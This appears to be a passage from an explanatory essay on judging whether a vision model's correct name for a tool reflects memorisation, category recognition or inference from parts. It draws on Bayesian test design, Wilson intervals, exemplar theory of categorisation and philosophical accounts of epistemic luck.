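The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the tester photographs the stretcher again from almost the same new angle, on the same plain background, and counts the result as a fourth test, reusing the viewpoint figures. The probability of near-duplicate recall falls from 34% to 17%, and that of category recognition rises to 81%. Neither change is justified, because the extra photograph was almost certain to give the same result.

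A model can also fail two tests for the same reason. If it can't make out small parts, it may miss the crossed levers and also report a serrated edge that isn't there. Suppose this is usually why a model that infers from parts misses the edit. The chance that it also cites an absent feature might then be 0.6 instead of 0.1. With the other figures unchanged, the probability of inference from parts comes to 5%, more than five times the original result.

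The general formula replaces the separate probabilities with a chain, in which each result depends on the earlier ones:

$$P(E_1,E_2,E_3\mid H)=P(E_1\mid H)\,P(E_2\mid E_1,H)\,P(E_3\mid E_1,E_2,H)$$

A tester rarely knows these probabilities, so it is usually better to remove the overlap, for example by dropping the pivot result if the model can't see whether the levers cross.

### From one tool to a rate

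The answer for a single tool rests mostly on assumed numbers, but with many tools the tester can measure how often the model changes the name correctly after an edit. Suppose the tester makes a diagnostic edit to each of 20 tools that the model named correctly, as in the paired-edit design, and the name changes correctly for six of them.

The observed rate is 30%, but another 20 tools would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin B. Wilson, works reasonably well for small samples. With an observed rate *p̂*, *n* tools and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

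$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Names changed correctly | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0% | 0% to 79% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |

The first row covers only the glove stretcher. The model's name for it did not change, but a model that reacted correctly to three out of four diagnostic edits would still give this result a quarter of the time.

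If a model changes its answer after six of 20 diagnostic edits, its true response rate could be anywhere from about one in seven to about half. The uncertainty is greater if the tools are not a random sample of the kind the tester wants to learn about. Five photographs each of four tools would provide much less information than photographs of 20 different tools, and a test on 20 hinged tools would show little about how the model names kitchen gadgets.

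Suppose the irrelevant edits also change the model's names for two other tools. There are then eight tools whose names change after only one of the two edits, six after the diagnostic edit and two after the irrelevant one. If both kinds of edit were equally likely to change a name, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time, so 20 tools would be too few to show that the model responds specifically to diagnostic parts.

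A rate of 30% can also arise in more than one way. The model might always respond to the edits of six tools and never to those of the other 14, or it might respond to each edit about 30% of the time. Sending each picture many times would distinguish these cases.

### Cases chosen after the fact

People usually see an identification like the glove stretcher because somebody found it impressive or absurd and passed it on, not because it came up in a random sample.

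If a model can name only 3% of rare tools and people try it on 100 of them, the chance of at least one correct name is 95%. Someone who sees only that success may think the model is good at identifying rare tools. A reader may also dismiss a model's explanations as worthless after seeing one false reason, even if the model gives false reasons for only 5% of its correct names. Among 100 correct names, the chance of at least one false reason is over 99%.

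When an example is shared because it is worth showing, the evidence to use in Bayes' rule is that somebody found such an example. Somebody almost certainly would, whether the model is good or bad, so this evidence should barely change the probability that the model is good. Counting every case avoids the problem. Jin and colleagues, for example, had physicians grade the explanations for all of GPT-4V's correct answers in a medical quiz.

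Choosing the test after seeing the answer causes the same problem within a single case. The tester decided that a false feature was telling only after noticing the serrated edge, and might have found an odd measurement, a wrong century or a mistaken material just as telling. Suppose there were ten such possible errors, and a model that inferred the name from the object's parts had an independent 10% chance of making each one. It would make at least one of them 65% of the time. With a 50% chance of each error, the other routes would produce at least one almost every time. A false reason would then be about 1.5 times as probable under the other routes as under inference from parts, compared with five times in the first table.

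### Naming by comparison with remembered examples

The calculation treats recall, recognition and inference as competing explanations. But one long-standing psychological account of how people categorise things suggests that recall and recognition are versions of the same process.

Medin and Schaffer set out this account, now called exemplar theory, in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978). The common view then was that people form a prototype, a summary of what is typical of a category, and compare new things with it. In experiments, people classified a category's central pattern, which they had never seen, almost as well as the patterns they had trained on. Several days later, they had forgotten more about the training patterns than about the central one.

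Medin and Schaffer proposed that people classify a new item by retrieving stored examples similar to it. People may also know general things about a category, but in this account they do not base the judgement on them. The central pattern does well because it resembles many stored examples at once. In their model, the probability of putting item *i* in category *J* is its total similarity to the stored members of *J*, divided by its total similarity to all stored examples:

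$$P(J\mid i)=\frac{\sum_{j\in J}s_{ij}}{\sum_{k}s_{ik}}$$

One model of how people classify objects gives each dimension, such as colour or form, a similarity between 0 and 1 and multiplies these numbers together. One large difference can then outweigh many resemblances. A mannequin, for example, looks like a person in many ways, but nobody takes it for one. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, this model consistently fitted people's choices better than models that added the similarities.

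The rule makes a difference to the pivot test. Suppose a model compares the edited photograph with one stored glove stretcher and one stored pair of pliers. These similarities are invented:

| Feature | Stored glove stretcher | Stored pliers |
|---|---|---|
| Blades | 1 | 0.3 |
| Handles | 1 | 0.6 |
| Backdrop | 1 | 1 |
| Pivot | 0.05 | 1 |
| Sum | 3.05 | 2.9 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Adding favours "glove stretcher", while multiplying gives "pliers" a probability of 0.18 / 0.23, or 78%. So a process that only compares pictures with stored examples can respond correctly to a diagnostic edit if it gives the pivot enough weight. This is a reason to doubt the 0.8 for near-duplicate recall in the first table.

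Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986 extended the theory to features that vary by degrees. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* describes examples as points in a space, with a similarity that decays exponentially with distance. With an attention weight *w<sub>m</sub>* for each dimension and a sensitivity *c*, the formulas are:

$$d_{ij}=\Big(\sum_m w_m\,|x_{im}-x_{jm}|^{r}\Big)^{1/r},\qquad s_{ij}=e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

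The exponent *r* is 1 for dimensions people can easily attend to separately, and 2 for those they tend to perceive as a whole. When *r* is 1, the exponential of the sum equals a product of one term per dimension, which is Medin and Schaffer's rule.

The sensitivity *c* controls how quickly an example's influence falls with distance. Suppose the memory holds a near-duplicate of the test photograph at distance 0.1, five other glove stretchers at distance 1 and five pairs of pliers at distance 1.5. The near-duplicate supplies 33% of the support for "glove stretcher" when *c* = 1 and 95% when *c* = 5. The same procedure therefore resembles category recognition at the first setting and near-duplicate recall at the second. Without the near-duplicate, "glove stretcher" would still be ahead of "pliers" at both settings, so a picture can supply nearly all the support for a name even when the same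 name would win without it.

### Replies to exemplar theory

The laboratory results do not settle how people recognise ordinary things. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Big Book of Concepts*, the psychologist Gregory Murphy objects that everyday categories have many members and a rich structure, and are easier to learn than the artificial ones in the experiments. He also argues that exemplar theory is worse at explaining how people apply what they know about a category to new cases, or how infants learn concepts.

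Tests with photographs support part of this objection. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, collected 511,400 judgements from 2,570 people about 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as birds and trucks. They represented the photographs with features from computer-vision models and found that prototype models predicted the judgements about as well as exemplar models. The choice of features had a large effect on both. When the features already place similar things close together, comparing a picture with a category's average may give much the same answer as comparing it with every example.

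According to *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026), models that store only examples can behave like learners that form abstractions first. A smooth pattern of correct names for the glove stretcher is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored a general rule.

Nosofsky and Johansen defend a purely exemplar-based account by pointing out that similarity changes as people attend to different dimensions and become more or less sensitive to differences. This reply helps the theory fit more results, but it makes more of the explanation depend on attention. For the glove stretcher, someone would still have to explain why the pivot gets so much weight. A learner could give it that weight after seeing many labelled tools, or after working out what the pivot does.

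Others doubt that a single process is enough. According to the review *Categorization*, the dominant view for decades was that one exemplar-based system handles all categories. A brain-imaging study, *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, identified both prototype and exemplar strategies in one task. In a summary of his book *Doing without Concepts*, Machery argues that no current theory of concepts explains all the known phenomena.

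Memorising and generalising can also happen together. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, people had to remember which background scene went with each cartoon animal. The scenes were all mountains or forests, though the task did not require noticing this. Afterwards, people could apply what they had learned to new animals.

Recall and category recognition are not clearly opposed, in people or in models. Medin and Schaffer described the retrieval of stored examples as "a device for reasoning by analogy". Recall differs more sharply from inference from parts, because inference can reach the right answer when the stored examples favour a wrong one, as in the tests with invented tools whose familiar parts work in a new way.

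### When a right name is lucky

If one process can produce both narrow recall and broad recognition, it is more useful to ask how easily the model could have given a wrong name instead of the right one. Philosophers have studied this question for human knowledge, and their tests also apply to a model's answers, whether or not the model has beliefs.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a success as lucky if it would have failed in many closely similar cases. A lottery win is lucky because the same ticket would usually lose if the balls fell slightly differently. Pritchard (2013), in *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, applies the idea to true beliefs. A belief is safe if the way the person formed it would not easily have led to a false one.

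Pritchard distinguishes this from luck in getting the evidence. Someone who happens to pass a door at the right moment and clearly overhears a reliable colleague is lucky to hear the remark, but what they come to believe is not true by luck. Similarly, a developer may have collected one museum's picture of a glove stretcher by chance. If the model then reliably matches other copies of that picture to its caption, it does not get the name right by luck when shown a copy.

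The same recall is right only by luck when the test photograph shows a different stretcher that happens to match the stored picture from this one angle. If the camera were turned slightly, the two would no longer match. A shortcut can be worse. Pritchard compares one of his cases to reading the time from a stopped clock, which is correct only if someone looks at the right minute. Similarly, a model that answered "glove stretcher" for every hinged tool on a grey backdrop would be right only when the tool happened to be a glove stretcher.

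Judging safety requires looking at the other answers the same method would give. In Pritchard's example, someone decides by tossing a coin that 2 + 2 = 4. The sum could not have been different, but the coin could easily have led to 5. For the glove stretcher, a tester should therefore include pliers, tongs and dilators, because a model that calls every tool a glove stretcher would also name a thousand glove stretchers correctly.

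The pivot test corresponds to a different condition, which philosophers call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. Pritchard argues that requiring sensitivity for knowledge demands too much. Suppose a woman has seen the odd socks worn all day by her colleague, who then takes the train home. The woman knows that her colleague is still wearing them. But she would believe this even if a thief had stolen the socks on the way, so her belief is not sensitive. It is still safe, because such thefts hardly ever happen.

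By the same argument, a model that fails the pivot test did not necessarily name the object by luck. If almost no tools combine a glove stretcher's blades with crossed levers, a model that ignores the pivot will seldom be wrong. In a workshop full of blunt-bladed tongs, the same model would often be wrong, and its correct answers would be lucky. The reliability of recognition therefore depends partly on what else the model is likely to be shown.

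### How far the comparison should reach

Looking only at the closest cases can hide a difference. Carter and Peterson, in *The Modal Account of Luck Revisited*, imagine a traveller whose train from Edinburgh reaches London on time, although it is usually late. Arriving by that train is lucky. If the traveller could have switched to a reliable coach whenever the train ran late, arriving on time by one means or the other is not lucky, even if the closest cases look the same. They therefore count more distant cases too, but give them less weight. Their measure, in the form of a sum, is:

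$$ml(E)=\sum_x w(x)\,\big(1-d(E,x)\big)$$

Here *d* is the share of cases at distance *x* in which the event happens, and *w* is the weight for that distance. A higher total means more luck. A tester can estimate *d* by measuring how often the model gives the right name, as in this invented example:

| Photograph | Weight | Success with near-duplicate recall | Success with category recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
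| Cropped copy of the original | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New view of the same stretcher | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Different stretcher | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The two routes look equally reliable on cropped copies alone. Over all three rows, near-duplicate recall scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.58, and category recognition scores 0.15. Near-duplicate recall would rank higher with any positive weights, but the size of the gap depends on the weights the tester chooses.

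A method can also succeed in all the close cases for a reason that has little to do with how good it is. Carter and Peterson discuss Jennifer Lackey's example of a woman who buries treasure in the only spot on her part of an island where roses would grow. A neighbour later digs there to plant a rose bush and finds the treasure. He would have found it in nearly any similar situation, yet Lackey considers the find lucky. Pritchard replies that "fortunate" is the better word. A test photograph can similarly match a training picture if the tester and the developer both took the top result of an image search for "glove stretcher". The model would then do well every time the tester repeated the search, but poorly on a photograph of a stretcher from someone's drawer.

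A model can also name an object correctly without using the good evidence available to it. Bondy and Pritchard (2018), in *Propositional epistemic luck, epistemic risk, and epistemic justification*, discuss people who have good evidence for a true belief but do not base the belief on it. They note that such a belief is no less likely to be true than a properly based one, but the difference still matters. In the constructed case, the uncrossed levers are in plain view, but the model may have named the tool without using them. A tester can see the difference when the levers change.

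Guindon (2025), in *Luck and normative achievements*, argues against safety as a condition on knowledge. Safety is useful for predicting a model's next answer whether or not knowledge requires it.

A harder objection concerns what to keep fixed when imagining similar cases. *On luck and modality* argues that whether an event counts as lucky depends on this choice, and that people can reasonably disagree about it. With the training data fixed, a model that has memorised the museum's picture will name every copy of it correctly, so its answer is not lucky. If the training data could easily have lacked that picture, and most models trained without it fail, the same answer depends on the picture happening to be in the data. Someone using one finished model can keep its data fixed, but a developer about to train the next model on a new collection cannot.
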